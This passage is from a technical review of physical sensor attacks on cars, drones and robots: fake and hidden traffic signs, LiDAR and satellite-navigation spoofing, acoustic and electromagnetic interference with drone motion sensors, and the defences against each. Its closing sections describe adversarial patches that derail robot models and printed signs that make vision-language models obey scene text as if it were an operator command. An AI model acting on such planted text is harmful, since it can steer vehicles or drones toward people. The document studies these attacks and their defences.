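| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 2 of 6 stop signs, 0 of 6 speed limits | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%, but those two worked in all three runs. In the original papers, the attacks had succeeded an average of 51.6% of the time on research detectors other than the ones they were prepared for. The two methods that worked on cars had succeeded less than 20% and less than 50% of the time in those tests, while the method with the best published score, almost 90%, failed on every car. Scores on research detectors were therefore a poor guide to which cars were vulnerable to which attacks.

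With only three runs per combination, an attack that succeeds 60% of the time would still fail all three about one time in 16. The overall pattern of 84 failures in 90 runs is much stronger evidence than zero successes in any single combination. However, all the tests took place in sunshine and at low speed, so the car had plenty of time to detect the sign.

Wang, Xie and colleagues placed a sign in view of a parked car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. C2, C3 and C4 still displayed the sign in every trial. An ordinary object tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds after it disappears. These cars seemed to store the sign and its position, and to delete the sign only after passing that position, a design the researchers call spatial memorization.

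### Why fake signs are easier than hidden ones

Memory changes what an attack has to do. To hide a sign, it must succeed every time the car has a chance to memorize the sign. To create a fake sign, it needs to succeed only once. If the car has m such chances and the attack succeeds in each with probability x, then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

The first formula is the continuity calculation, but it counts chances to memorize a sign instead of frames. Wang, Xie and colleagues consider two to five chances realistic at normal speeds. With five chances and a 50% success rate in each, an attack hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a fake one 97% of the time. Averaging the success rate over all frames would give 50% for both.

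They then recalculated the success rates of published attacks with memory included, using measurements of printed signs and research detectors. The strongest hiding method fell from 87% to 45%, and the other two fell from 57% and 48% to about 7% and 5%. Judged frame by frame, the strongest hiding method looked about three times as effective as a fake sign from the same paper. With memory included, the fake sign succeeded 88% of the time, almost twice as often as the hiding method.

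The formulas assume that each chance is independent. In practice, successes cluster from one frame to the next, which makes hiding a sign easier than the formula predicts and faking one harder. The real gap between the two success rates is therefore probably smaller than 3% versus 97%.

Memory also can't explain which cars resisted the attacks. C1, the only car without memory, recognized every altered stop sign, while C2 had memory and missed two. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor. Another possibility is that the manufacturers' detectors differ from the research models that the patterns were designed to fool.

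A later experiment on two production cars fits the prediction that showing a car a fake sign is easier than hiding a real one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that fake 5-kilometre-per-hour speed limit and "Children Crossing" signs appeared on the cars' displays in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. The researchers cleared the car's memory between runs so that one success could not carry over to the next. But they used a different attack on different cars from the earlier work, and they did not try to hide signs from the same vehicles. The high success rate could therefore come from a better fake as well as from the cars' memory.

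Both studies of production cars measured what appeared on the display, not changes in driving. If a car only displays the signs it recognizes, a misread sign can cause harm only through the driver's response, and the driver can usually see the road and may ignore an absurd speed limit. A car that adjusts its own speed to the signs lacks this safeguard unless the driver steps in. Wang, Xie and colleagues reported their results to all four manufacturers.

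The same asymmetry applies to defences. If a car remembers signs, a safeguard against hidden signs only has to let the car detect the real sign once, briefly, whereas one against fakes has to reject the fake every time the car might memorize it. A manufacturer could require the car to see a sign for longer before storing it, which would make it harder to fool the car with a fake but easier to hide a real sign.

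### SEPG's eight findings

Zhang and colleagues represented many attacks as graphs, including the phantom vehicle and the stop sign. From the whole set, they derived eight general findings about when an attack on a sensor can affect a vehicle.

| Finding | Reason or example |
|---|---|
| 1. Sensor fusion is a serious obstacle to attacks on one sensor, and few studies test it | The camera may still detect an object missing from the LiDAR data |
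| 2. Precision often falls in real conditions | Weather, light and aim vary, and an attacker rarely knows the car's exact software |
| 3. Some attacks work only if the error lasts | Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection |
| 4. The error usually has to be close to the car | Nearby objects produce more detailed data, which is harder to falsify |
| 5. A real driving system is more than a chain of AI models | Ordinary rules and filters can stop an error |
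| 6. Indirect errors cause harm only in particular situations | The effect of a late detection depends on the speeds of both vehicles |
| 7. Tracking and prediction can enlarge a detection error | The original error must be precise and long-lasting |
| 8. Position errors spread to other parts of the system | Detection, prediction and planning all use the car's estimate of its own position |

Findings 4 and 7 together explain the two routes in the phantom example, and Finding 6 applies to the traffic signs. A car that misses a stop sign at an empty crossing breaks a rule without hitting anyone. Researchers have rarely studied what happens when a car misses other kinds of sign.

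The fifth finding casts doubt on many published success rates, because researchers often approximate a self-driving car by connecting a detector, a tracker and a predictor. Apollo and Autoware, the two open-source systems in the survey closest to commercial practice, choose between several algorithms according to the situation. Earlier attacks fooled Apollo's neural predictor, but Apollo uses it only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it bases its prediction mainly on the lanes. It also smooths each object's path before predicting, and it may not predict any movement for an object moving too slowly.

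The experiment with the parked car depended on a predictor turning a small detection error into false movement. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would not make a prediction for such a static object, so it would lack this link. An analyst therefore has to check the software of the particular car before copying a link from someone else's graph.

Zhang and colleagues also list 12 underexplored routes by which sensor errors could reach a physical effect.

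Their findings don't cover end-to-end driving models, in which one neural network turns camera images into driving decisions. Such a model may have no separate tracker to prolong a phantom or preserve a sign. *AD$^2$* (2026) examines attacks on the cameras of end-to-end driving agents in a closed loop, where the agent's own movement changes what it sees next, and proposes a detector as a safeguard. Researchers need to test these models on complete drives because the models have few intermediate steps to inspect.

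### How much fusion protects a car

Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in Zhang and colleagues' survey, researchers had evaluated only four under sensor fusion. The published tests don't show which of the other 55, if any, would work on a car that combines its sensors. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) found the same gap in a review of 48 studies, most of which attacked a single sensor in isolation, and also found little testing in real conditions.

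Khan, Islam and Hasan distinguish two main designs. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before detecting objects. Late fusion detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then matches the results, for example by checking whether a box from the LiDAR overlaps enough with a box from the camera.

With late fusion, designers have to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses a real object 1% of the time and reports a false one 1% of the time, and their errors are independent.

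| Rule | Real object missed | False object accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report it | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.01% | About 2% |

The strict rule blocks most phantoms, but it also discards a pedestrian whom only the LiDAR can detect in the dark. The lenient rule keeps the pedestrian but also accepts the phantom. Real systems weigh confidence scores rather than simply applying either rule, but they face the same trade-off. SEPG records which sensor prevails only as a comment on the link, and the whole route to braking may depend on whether that comment is true for the particular car.

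The very small numbers in the table also depend on the sensors failing independently, but an attacker may be able to make them fail together. Zhang and colleagues cite a physical object that both a camera and a LiDAR failed to detect, and an attack that changed only the LiDAR data and still determined the fused result. Khan, Islam and Hasan simulated false signals on two sensors at once and obtained phantoms with high confidence scores. They conclude that the logic for reconciling the sensors can itself become a point of failure. Their experiment was entirely digital, so it shows a weakness in the logic but gives little evidence of how easily someone could exploit it on a road.

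Benchmark tests show that sensor fusion makes systems more robust against attacks on one sensor. The best-supported view is that fusion blocks many of these attacks, although the share is not yet known. In a safety assessment, the presence of both a camera and a LiDAR is weak evidence that a car can withstand such an attack. A test in which one sensor is wrong and the other is right would provide much better evidence.

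### Newer LiDARs

Many recent LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random or give the pulses a recognizable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, but the features also make it harder for an attacker to place false points. A timing mismatch of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres, so if the attacker can't predict when the LiDAR will fire, the points scatter and no longer form the shape of a car.

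Published opinions on these protections seem to conflict. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a study of attacks on LiDAR-based localization, describes LiDARs with such features as an effective defence against injected points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier research in which none of the protections was enough to ensure that a car detected pedestrians.

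Randomizing the timing of a lidar's laser pulses protects better against phantoms than against attacks that hide real objects. To create a phantom, an attacker has to put false points in the right places, which is much harder when the timing is unpredictable. To hide a real object, an attacker only has to drown out its echoes, so the exact position of the false points matters much less. Even against phantoms, the protection is incomplete. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports attack success rates above 35% against industry-grade detectors despite random timing, and notes that some false points still get through if the timing doesn't vary enough.

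The strongest evidence that attackers can remove objects from LiDAR data comes from *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025). Using equipment up to 110 metres away, the researchers hid an object from a vehicle moving at 60 kilometres per hour. The attack had a success rate of at least 96% until the vehicle was 20 metres from the object, which was its braking distance. The method can also work against pulse fingerprinting if the attacker has some knowledge of the LiDAR's scan timing.

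This is more realistic than a test on a stationary sensor. A person drove the experimental vehicle on a private road. In the removal test with Autoware in control, the speed was only 5 kilometres per hour, to avoid damaging the facilities. The study therefore demonstrates a lasting sensor failure at road speed, but an effect on a self-driving vehicle only at walking pace. It does not show a self-driving car hitting something at 60 kilometres per hour, and a camera or radar might have detected the object the sensor missed.

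Newer designs try to recognize the LiDAR's own light more reliably. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* proposes a chip that chooses random parameters for each shot and uses only echoes that match. The design assumes that an attacker may know the method but can't predict the parameters. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* presents a method that aims to recover the scene after an attack. It uses the full returning signal because, once the sensor has reduced that signal to a list of positions, false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

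### Consistency checks

False objects often don't behave like real ones. A real car blocks the laser, so the LiDAR should get few returns from the space behind the car. A real car also moves smoothly and looks like the same car from one frame to the next. Zhang and colleagues classify safeguards that test such relationships as consistency checks, which work because many attacks lack precision or continuity. The checks are most useful outdoors, where there is plenty to compare.

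*MirrorGuard* shows that such a safeguard can work without removing every false point. It immediately releases about 95% of the points in a real scan and holds back the rest. In one set of simulations, between 22 and 40 phantom points still got through in each run, but they never formed a track. The vehicle didn't stop, and the car behind never came closer than 2 metres, its normal gap at a standstill. On the SEPG graph, the safeguard breaks the link between the false returns and the track, so the later links don't follow.

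False distances to real objects are harder to check. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that state-of-the-art defences did not work against the ones they created, perhaps because the object was real and only its position was wrong. They propose finding and suppressing suspicious distances with the stereo software's own similarity scores, which measure how well points in the two images match.

If the earlier safeguards fail, monitors on the planner or controller can still limit unsafe commands. They work best against large or lasting deviations and may miss subtle ones. Cars can also compare observations with nearby vehicles, but this depends on communication and trust between vehicles, and the shared data may be false.

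A car also needs a suitable response when a check fails. If it brakes hard whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can trigger hard braking just by making them disagree. If it ignores every doubtful object, it may hit a real one. Slowing down gently while the sensors take more readings reduces both risks, but only if the object is far enough away.

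## Drones: false motion and position readings

A drone held up by rotors has to keep correcting its tilt to stay in the air, so it can't slow down to take more readings when its sensor data seems unreliable, as a car can. It relies on an inertial measurement unit (IMU) for those corrections, and false IMU readings can make it fall almost at once. False satellite positions act much more slowly, and may take minutes to push a drone a few metres off course.

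### From motion sensor to rotor

False motion readings have a shorter route to physical harm than any of the errors in headsets or cars:

motion sensor → state estimate → stabilizing controller → rotors

The error doesn't have to fool an AI model or a planner. The controller compares the rotation that the pilot or autopilot requested with the rotation that the gyroscope measured. If e is the difference, the most common type of controller calculates

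correction = K_P × e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (change in e)

where the three K values set the strength of each response. A gyroscope reading that swings rapidly makes both e and its change large, so the controller sends large, rapidly changing commands to the rotors. The drone then really does tilt, and the controller has to correct that movement using the same false readings.

*Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that two widely used open-source flight programs sample the IMU 250 and 400 times a second. At the higher rate, a check that needed 50 readings to distinguish a false vibration from a gust of wind would take an eighth of a second. In that time, a drone rotating at 200 degrees per second would tilt by 25 degrees. A check that used only two or three readings would be fast enough, but it would probably mistake many real gusts for false data.

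In Zhang and colleagues' SEPG for this attack, a planning error comes between the IMU error and the collision. They seem to use "planning error" for faulty control commands as well. An analyst who took the label literally might put a safeguard in the planner, where it would have no effect because the error goes straight to the controller. Xu and colleagues' direct path from operation state to controller describes the route better.

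### The 2015 flight tests

Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, tested whether sound could bring down a drone, using the same weakness that later researchers exploited in headsets. They exposed 15 gyroscope models to sound and found that seven gave false readings. Some of the other eight may also be vulnerable, because the manufacturers' data sheets for five of them listed a resonance (a vibration to which the sensor is especially sensitive) that the experiment did not find.

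The researchers then built two drones with affected gyroscopes and attached a small speaker to each.

| | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| False rotation readings | All three axes | Vertical axis only |
| Other sensor for the affected rotation | None reported | Magnetometer, which works as a compass |
| Result in flight | Lost control and crashed in all 20 trials | No effect |

In a recorded flight, the first drone dropped as soon as the sound started, although the pilot's throttle was set for a slow climb. It climbed normally again once the sound stopped. Son and colleagues traced the drop to the drone's flight software, which passed the gyroscope data to the control calculation without checking or filtering it. The false readings outweighed the pilot's commands, and the rotor commands jumped between their minimum and maximum values.

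Son and colleagues say the second drone stayed up because only one axis was affected and the magnetometer also senses rotation about that axis. But the affected axis was the vertical one, and a false reading about it makes a drone turn on the spot rather than tip over, as false readings about the other two axes would. The drone might therefore have stayed up even without the magnetometer, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

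The 20 crashes are strong evidence for the whole pathway from corrupted sensor input to crash in one drone. They are much weaker evidence for an attack from a distance, because the speaker was on the drone. Son and colleagues only calculated the possible range.

### Why a second motion sensor may not help

Many flight controllers now carry several IMUs. Zhang and colleagues note that the Pixhawk, a common flight controller, combines IMUs with different resonances, so a sound that disturbs one may leave another unaffected. If two sensors disagree, the software can detect a problem, but it needs a third source to tell which one is correct.

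Using sensors with different resonant frequencies also protects only against sound. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (2023), Jang, Cho and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to corrupt data travelling from the IMU to the flight controller. The controller would receive false readings even when the IMU measured the drone's motion correctly. The attack worked regardless of the sensor's make because the controller's circuit board picked up the interference like an antenna.

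The corrupted data enters the control calculation twice. An outer loop uses the estimated tilt to choose a target angle, and an inner loop uses the raw rotation readings to calculate the force needed to reach it. The angle and the force are then both wrong, and the resulting movement makes the next error larger. From several metres away, Jang and colleagues made hovering drones crash instantly.

The researchers ran these experiments in a shielded chamber because regulations don't allow such strong transmissions in the open. According to *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, a supplementary page about the experiments, the chamber also blocked satellite signals. Drones with a Pixhawk controller could not hover there without those signals, and DJI's commercial drones needed at least 15 metres of height. The crashes show that corrupted sensor input can bring down a drone, but there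 is little evidence on how the attack would work against an ordinary commercial drone outdoors.

On an SEPG, two IMUs can look like independent sources even if their data passes through the same vulnerable circuit board. An analyst should add the board to the graph as a shared point of failure. Shielding the board and its wiring would address that failure, while adding another IMU to the same board might not.

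### Filters and recovery

Filtering out rapid vibrations doesn't reliably protect a drone against sound, even though the drone's real movements are much slower. Jeong and colleagues traced the problem to the flight controller, which reads its sensors at slightly irregular intervals. On the commercial drone they measured, a 3DR Solo, the interval was around 4 milliseconds and typically varied by about a tenth of a millisecond. This variation is harmless in normal flight, but it spreads a false vibration across many frequencies, including the low ones that the filter has to let through.

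They confirmed this on the same drone by adding false readings in its software. The drone crashed with its normal timing, but not when they made the timing of the false readings perfectly regular. The result also counts against an earlier proposal to read the sensors at random moments, because random timing makes a drone harder for an attacker to steer but easier to crash.

Recovery software is meant to keep a drone flying after its sensor readings become false. One approach replaces the false readings with data from unaffected sensors. Jang and colleagues cite a controller that let a drone hover using only its accelerometer while its gyroscope was unreliable, and Zhang and colleagues cite one that uses rotor-speed sensors. Rotor speeds can be used to estimate how the drone should be turning, but they don't account for wind, so the estimate gets worse with time. Jeong and colleagues write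 that earlier recovery methods worked for only a few seconds. That might be long enough to land from a low height, but not to complete a delivery.

The paper's own method needs no sensor besides the IMU. A neural network trained on pairs of clean and corrupted signals takes about one second of IMU data and estimates what the readings should have been. The table gives the error that remained after correction.

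| Test | Gyroscope error | Accelerometer error |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit board shaken by hand, false signal added in software | 15 degrees per second | 2.0 m/s² |
| Circuit board lying still, real sound | 1.4 degrees per second | 0.9 m/s² |
| Recorded flight data, false signal added in software | Up to 5.7 degrees per second | Up to 4.1 m/s² |

These are large improvements, but the accelerometer error in the flight data is still up to two fifths of gravitational acceleration. None of the three tests used the network to control a flying drone exposed to sound. The test with real sound was also the easiest in one respect, because the board wasn't moving and the correct readings were almost constant.

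The choice of controller also affects how much bad sensor readings disturb a drone's flight. *Control of Fully Actuated Aerial Vehicles* (2026) compares two controllers during hovering, with random noise added to their feedback. At every noise level, the controller that used measured accelerations to correct itself kept the vehicle closer to its intended position and angle than the one that relied on a mathematical model of the vehicle. The same controller might not do better under attack, though, because a false signal that keeps pushing in one direction is harder to average out than random noise.

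*REFLEX* (2026) describes a recovery controller for drones that have hit something. It steadies the drone without a usable position estimate, helps restore that estimate, and checks that the estimate is consistent before returning to normal control. This check would also be useful after an attack, because a drone that resumed its mission too early would follow the same false data again. But *REFLEX* needs informative IMU readings, so it is better suited to recovering from a lost position estimate than from a corrupted motion sensor.

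### A drone that follows the wrong person

The most recent flight tests concern a less direct effect of false motion readings. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorized mount with its own gyroscope that keeps the picture steady. Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, disturbed that gyroscope on a commercial drone while its built-in tracking software was watching one of two people. The pathway goes through the camera:

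false gimbal motion → needless correction → shifted picture → tracker selects the wrong person → drone follows that person

In flight, the tracker switched to the other person in 60% of trials, and either switched or lost its target in 80%. The study's headline attack success rate of 95.5% is an average over 11 test conditions, ten of which used a drone on a bench. The bench tests alone average 97%, and the only flight condition was the least successful.

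The drone hovered during these tests, and the success rates measure which person the tracker selected. The drone would probably then follow that person, since the software is designed to do so, but the success rates don't measure this. The researchers had also attached the device to the drone, so in practice an attacker would need access to the drone before the flight.

In simulation, trackers with extra protection against camera movement or confusion between similar objects did no better than simpler ones. They often kept tracking the wrong person when a simpler tracker would have lost both people. Losing the target may be the safer failure, because the drone can stop and prompt its operator to select the person again. Strong simulated wind sometimes made a tracker lose its target but rarely made it switch to another person, so an unexplained switch could be a warning sign. Doubling the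 camera's frame rate reduced switches because the picture moved less between frames.

### The slower route through satellite navigation

An outdoor drone gets its position from satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, leaving the receiver with no position, while spoofing replaces them with imitations, so that the receiver reports a false one. Xu and colleagues point out that jamming is generally easier to detect. A drone that loses its position can warn its operator, hold itself level and land, although it may drift with the wind. It may not do any of this if it receives a false position and detects no fault.

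The error has more steps to pass through than a false motion reading:

false satellite position → fused position → navigation → course → stabilizing controller → rotors

The stabilizing controller works correctly throughout, keeping the drone level and flying it smoothly along the wrong course. A collision happens only if there is an obstacle on that course.

Spoofing is easier to notice when the false position moves quickly. If the position jumps by 50 metres in a second, the IMU and the satellite receiver obviously disagree. But a false position that drifts by 1 centimetre per second moves only a millimetre between readings from a receiver that reports ten times a second, far less than the receiver's ordinary error. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), false signals of this kind produced an error of 3.6 metres after 400 seconds.

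This leaves plenty of time for a check, but the check must use information that the false signal hasn't affected. Drones in a group can measure the distances between them, but those distances can't reveal an error that shifts every position by the same amount. In the study, independent reference points kept the error near half a metre. When the reference points themselves drifted in the same direction as the attack, simple detection worked only 12% of the time. A method that also used data from before the attack worked 97% of the time.

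Zhang and colleagues consider satellite spoofing hard to control precisely, since attackers can usually set the false position only to within metres, and note that cameras, LiDAR and IMUs can reduce its effect. The false position gets through only if satellite data dominates the fused estimate. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), however, reports that on small drones, vibration, temperature changes and electrical noise can hide the signs of an attack or cause false alarms, and that comparing sensors doesn't help if an attacker makes all of them agree. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) puts a monitor outside a simulated drone's flight software, where it can give early warnings without slowing the control loop, though a warning helps only if the operator or the drone still has a safe way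 to respond.

### The Front Eagle and the Adalynn

Interference with satellite navigation also affects ships and aircraft, often near conflicts. On 17 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the oil tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided off the United Arab Emirates, near the Strait of Hormuz. The coast guard evacuated 24 people from the *Adalynn*.

Interference with satellite navigation was widespread in the area at the time. Two days before the collision, ship-tracking data showed the *Front Eagle* on land in Iran. A false position suggests spoofing, although jamming can also make a receiver report erratic positions. Ships broadcast the position from their satellite receiver to other ships, so one ship's error can appear on another's display.

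The interference and the collision are both well documented, and the collision has been attributed to the interference, but official statements in the following days did not establish that link. A false position could lead an officer to misjudge where the other ship is and turn too late or the wrong way. The UAE's energy ministry said that preliminary information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Frontline, the company behind the *Front Eagle*, called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict.

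The ministry attributes the collision to a failure of human judgement. Radar and a lookout on the bridge can detect a nearby ship without a satellite signal, so they should have prevented the collision even if both ships' reported positions were false. A small drone may have neither, and its operator may see only the position that the drone reports.

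## Robots run by vision-language models: altered images and text in the scene

In a robot run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single neural network turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bottle in the pot", into movements. This leaves few opportunities to check the images against a separate source, as a ship's officer can do by comparing the position on a display with the radar.

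### From a camera frame to a movement

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, describe the usual design:

1. A visual encoder divides each camera image into small regions and turns each region into a list of numbers.
2. Speech recognition converts a spoken instruction into text, and a text encoder turns the text into similar lists.
3. A language model combines the image and the instruction and produces action tokens, which are codes for movements.
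4. An action decoder converts the tokens into changes in the position and angle of the robot's hand, and into opening or closing the gripper.

Some models represent movements as tokens chosen from a fixed set. If the hand can move up to 2 centimetres either way in one step, and the model divides that range into 256 intervals, each token specifies the movement to within about 0.16 millimetres. Other models produce continuous movements, for example by starting from random ones and refining them.

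In symbols, the movement at time t is

a_t = f(x_t, l)

where x_t is the current image, l is the instruction and f is the whole model. Each movement changes the next image, so an early error can grow over a long task.

Attention is the part of the model that sets how much each image region contributes to a movement. The model gives every region a score s and converts the scores into shares:

share of region i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^s over all regions)

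The shares always add up to 100%. If an image has 256 regions that all score 0, each gets about 0.4%. If one region's score then rises to 6, that region takes 61% and the others fall to about 0.15% each. The bottle and the gripper are still in the image, but they now have very little influence on the movement. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports this pattern with printed patches. The model's attention moved to the patch at the first step and stayed there for the rest of the task.

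In the warehouse robot, an engineer can put a check between the detector and the cost map, or between the planner and the controller. A VLA model combines these stages in one network. The values that pass between its layers have no assigned meaning, so a safeguard has to act on the images, the model's training or the movement commands the model outputs.

Other robots use a vision-language model only as a planner. The model receives an image of the scene and writes a command such as "stop", which conventional software carries out. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a typical version with four layers: a user interface, the planner, a translator that turns the planner's output into actions, and a low-level controller. People can read the planner's commands, but the same model still both interprets the scene and chooses what to do.

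### False images, misread images and misplaced authority

Merging the links makes it harder to tell what went wrong. A robot arm that misses the bottle may have suffered any of three failures:

- **The sensor reports falsely.** A laser saturates the camera, and the image no longer shows the bottle.
- **The model misinterprets a true image.** The camera accurately records a printed pattern on the table, but the pattern makes the model send the arm the wrong way.
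- **The model gives text the authority of an instruction.** The camera records a sign accurately and the model reads it correctly, but then acts on it as if the robot's operator had written it.

A second camera may help if something has blinded the first, but it would record the same printed pattern and the same sign. Training on altered images may help with the pattern, but better perception doesn't help with the sign because the model has already read it correctly.

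### Physical interference with cameras and microphones

*Phantom Menace* deals mainly with false sensor readings. Lu and colleagues studied eight known ways of disturbing a sensor from outside, six for cameras and two for microphones, using lasers, projected images, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. They first simulated the effects on four VLA models in LIBERO, a simulator for robot tasks. They then tested a real arm, fitted with two cameras and a microphone, on picking up a block and placing it elsewhere. Each model made ten attempts under each condition.

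| Real arm | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Six camera attacks combined | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| False speech added | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Under the camera attacks, the arm completed its task in 12 of 240 attempts (5%), compared with 33 of 40 without interference. In some dangerous failures, grippers opened unexpectedly and dropped what they held, or arms hit objects or nearby structures, damaging the objects or the gripper. In other cases, the arm picked up the wrong object or moved erratically. The paper reports no injuries and doesn't count each kind of failure, so it shows that collisions can happen but not how likely they are.

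Two of the models did far worse on the real arm than in simulation, although Lu and colleagues consider the real and simulated results closely aligned. In the simulator, a strong projected image lowered π0's average success only from 94% to 91%, and π0-fast's from 86% to 84%. On the real arm, π0 succeeded once in ten attempts and π0-fast never did. The researchers suggest that these models may have memorized which movements go with which simulated scene. This could explain the difference, since the models had only an hour of recorded demonstrations from the real arm. A model that does well in a familiar simulator may therefore be much easier to disrupt in a new workplace.

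The microphone tests show how much each model relies on the instruction. When noise drowned out the instruction in simulation, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98% of the tasks in one set, where the scene alone indicated the task. In another set, where the same scene could go with several goals, the model's success rate fell to 10%. A robot that loses its instruction may therefore do whatever task it associates with the scene, which could be hazardous if the operator had asked for something else.

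The false spoken instruction was to stay still, so the attack was meant to leave the arm idle rather than make it move violently. The attack worked best on OpenVLA-OFT, which has an extra component that makes it follow instructions more closely. The two π0 models mostly carried on with the original task. They may have been less affected because their actions depend less on language, which would be a drawback in ordinary use.

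Ten attempts per condition are enough to show a drop from 10 successes to none, but not to measure success rates precisely. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 30%.

### A printed patch in front of a robot arm

The June 2026 patch study tested whether a true but misleading image could have a similar effect. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang et al. (2025) had used patches to reduce success on some simulated tasks by up to 100%. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) say in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that this earlier work assumed the attacker could see the robot's entire task in advance. They let the attacker see only the beginning.

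The physical test used a real robot arm running OpenVLA and a printed patch stood in view of the camera above the arm. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

With 50 attempts per condition, drops of 60 and 50 percentage points are far too large to be due to chance, and they measure the effect on the whole system.

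The robot interacted with the wrong objects and did not finish its tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues report no collision, excessive force or injury. But in a simulated test, the patch changed the arm's intended direction in its first frame, mostly by 30 to 60 degrees. Such a change could be dangerous next to a person, but the study didn't measure contact with people or how hard the arm might hit something.

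Part of the drop might also have occurred with any eye-catching object in the workspace. The physical test had no trials with an ordinary printed picture in the same place. In Yin and Zhang's simulations, a random pattern raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23% to 50%, and a patch designed to mislead the model raised it to 100%. The design clearly matters, but how much of the drop it caused on the real arm is unknown.

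It is also uncertain why the patch works. Wang, Han and colleagues found that the model's attention for words such as "bowl" moved away from the bowl, but they treat this as an indicator, not proof, of the cause. Yin and Zhang found that training that protected attention restored most of the lost performance, which is stronger evidence for the attention explanation.

The attacker in the June study also needed information from inside the model, so the results don't extend to models whose internal workings are hidden. Keeping a model private may offer some protection, but many robots use open models that anyone can download. Simple image processing offered almost no protection. In simulation, the attack caused failure in 81% of attempts without a defence, 79% with image compression and 80% with blurring. Short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt, because the arm could correct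 small errors before it finished.

### Signs that a model reads correctly

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether misleading signs in a robot's surroundings could change the decisions of two vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. Most of the team worked at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the paper was due to be presented at a 2026 conference on secure machine learning.

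The researchers gave the models three tasks: choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, identifying a particular police car from the air, and choosing a driving command. The table gives the share of wrong answers that matched the attacker's aim, on images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o without a sign | GPT-4o with a sign | InternVL without a sign | InternVL with a sign |
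|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a landing roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Identify a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Choose a driving command | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives attack success rates of 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for landing. The paper's own headline figure for landing is 72.8%, a small difference compared with the size of the effect.

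InternVL often chose the attacker's answer even without a sign. In the driving task it did so a third of the time, and the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. Ordinary mistakes are therefore a larger safety problem for that model than the sign. GPT-4o made almost no such mistakes without a sign but was much more vulnerable when a sign was present, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. The signs also worked in Chinese and Spanish, so a safeguard built around English phrases would miss some of them. Both models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

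The percentages in the table count component-level successes, based on the model's answers. The consequences would also differ by task. Landing on an occupied roof or driving towards pedestrians endangers people, whereas following the wrong car ruins a search but does not in itself endanger anyone.

In one test, Burbano and colleagues connected the landing model to a simulated drone. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. The sign therefore led the whole machine to act dangerously, though only in simulation.

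The researchers also placed printed signs in front of a small robotic car in a university building, with another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o gave the unsafe command to go forward 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with one beside it. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with one on the vehicle and 42% with one beside it. These are rates of unsafe commands in response to photographs taken under different conditions, not collision rates. UC Santa Cruz reports that the signs overrode the car's navigation, but neither its account nor the researchers' gives a crash rate.

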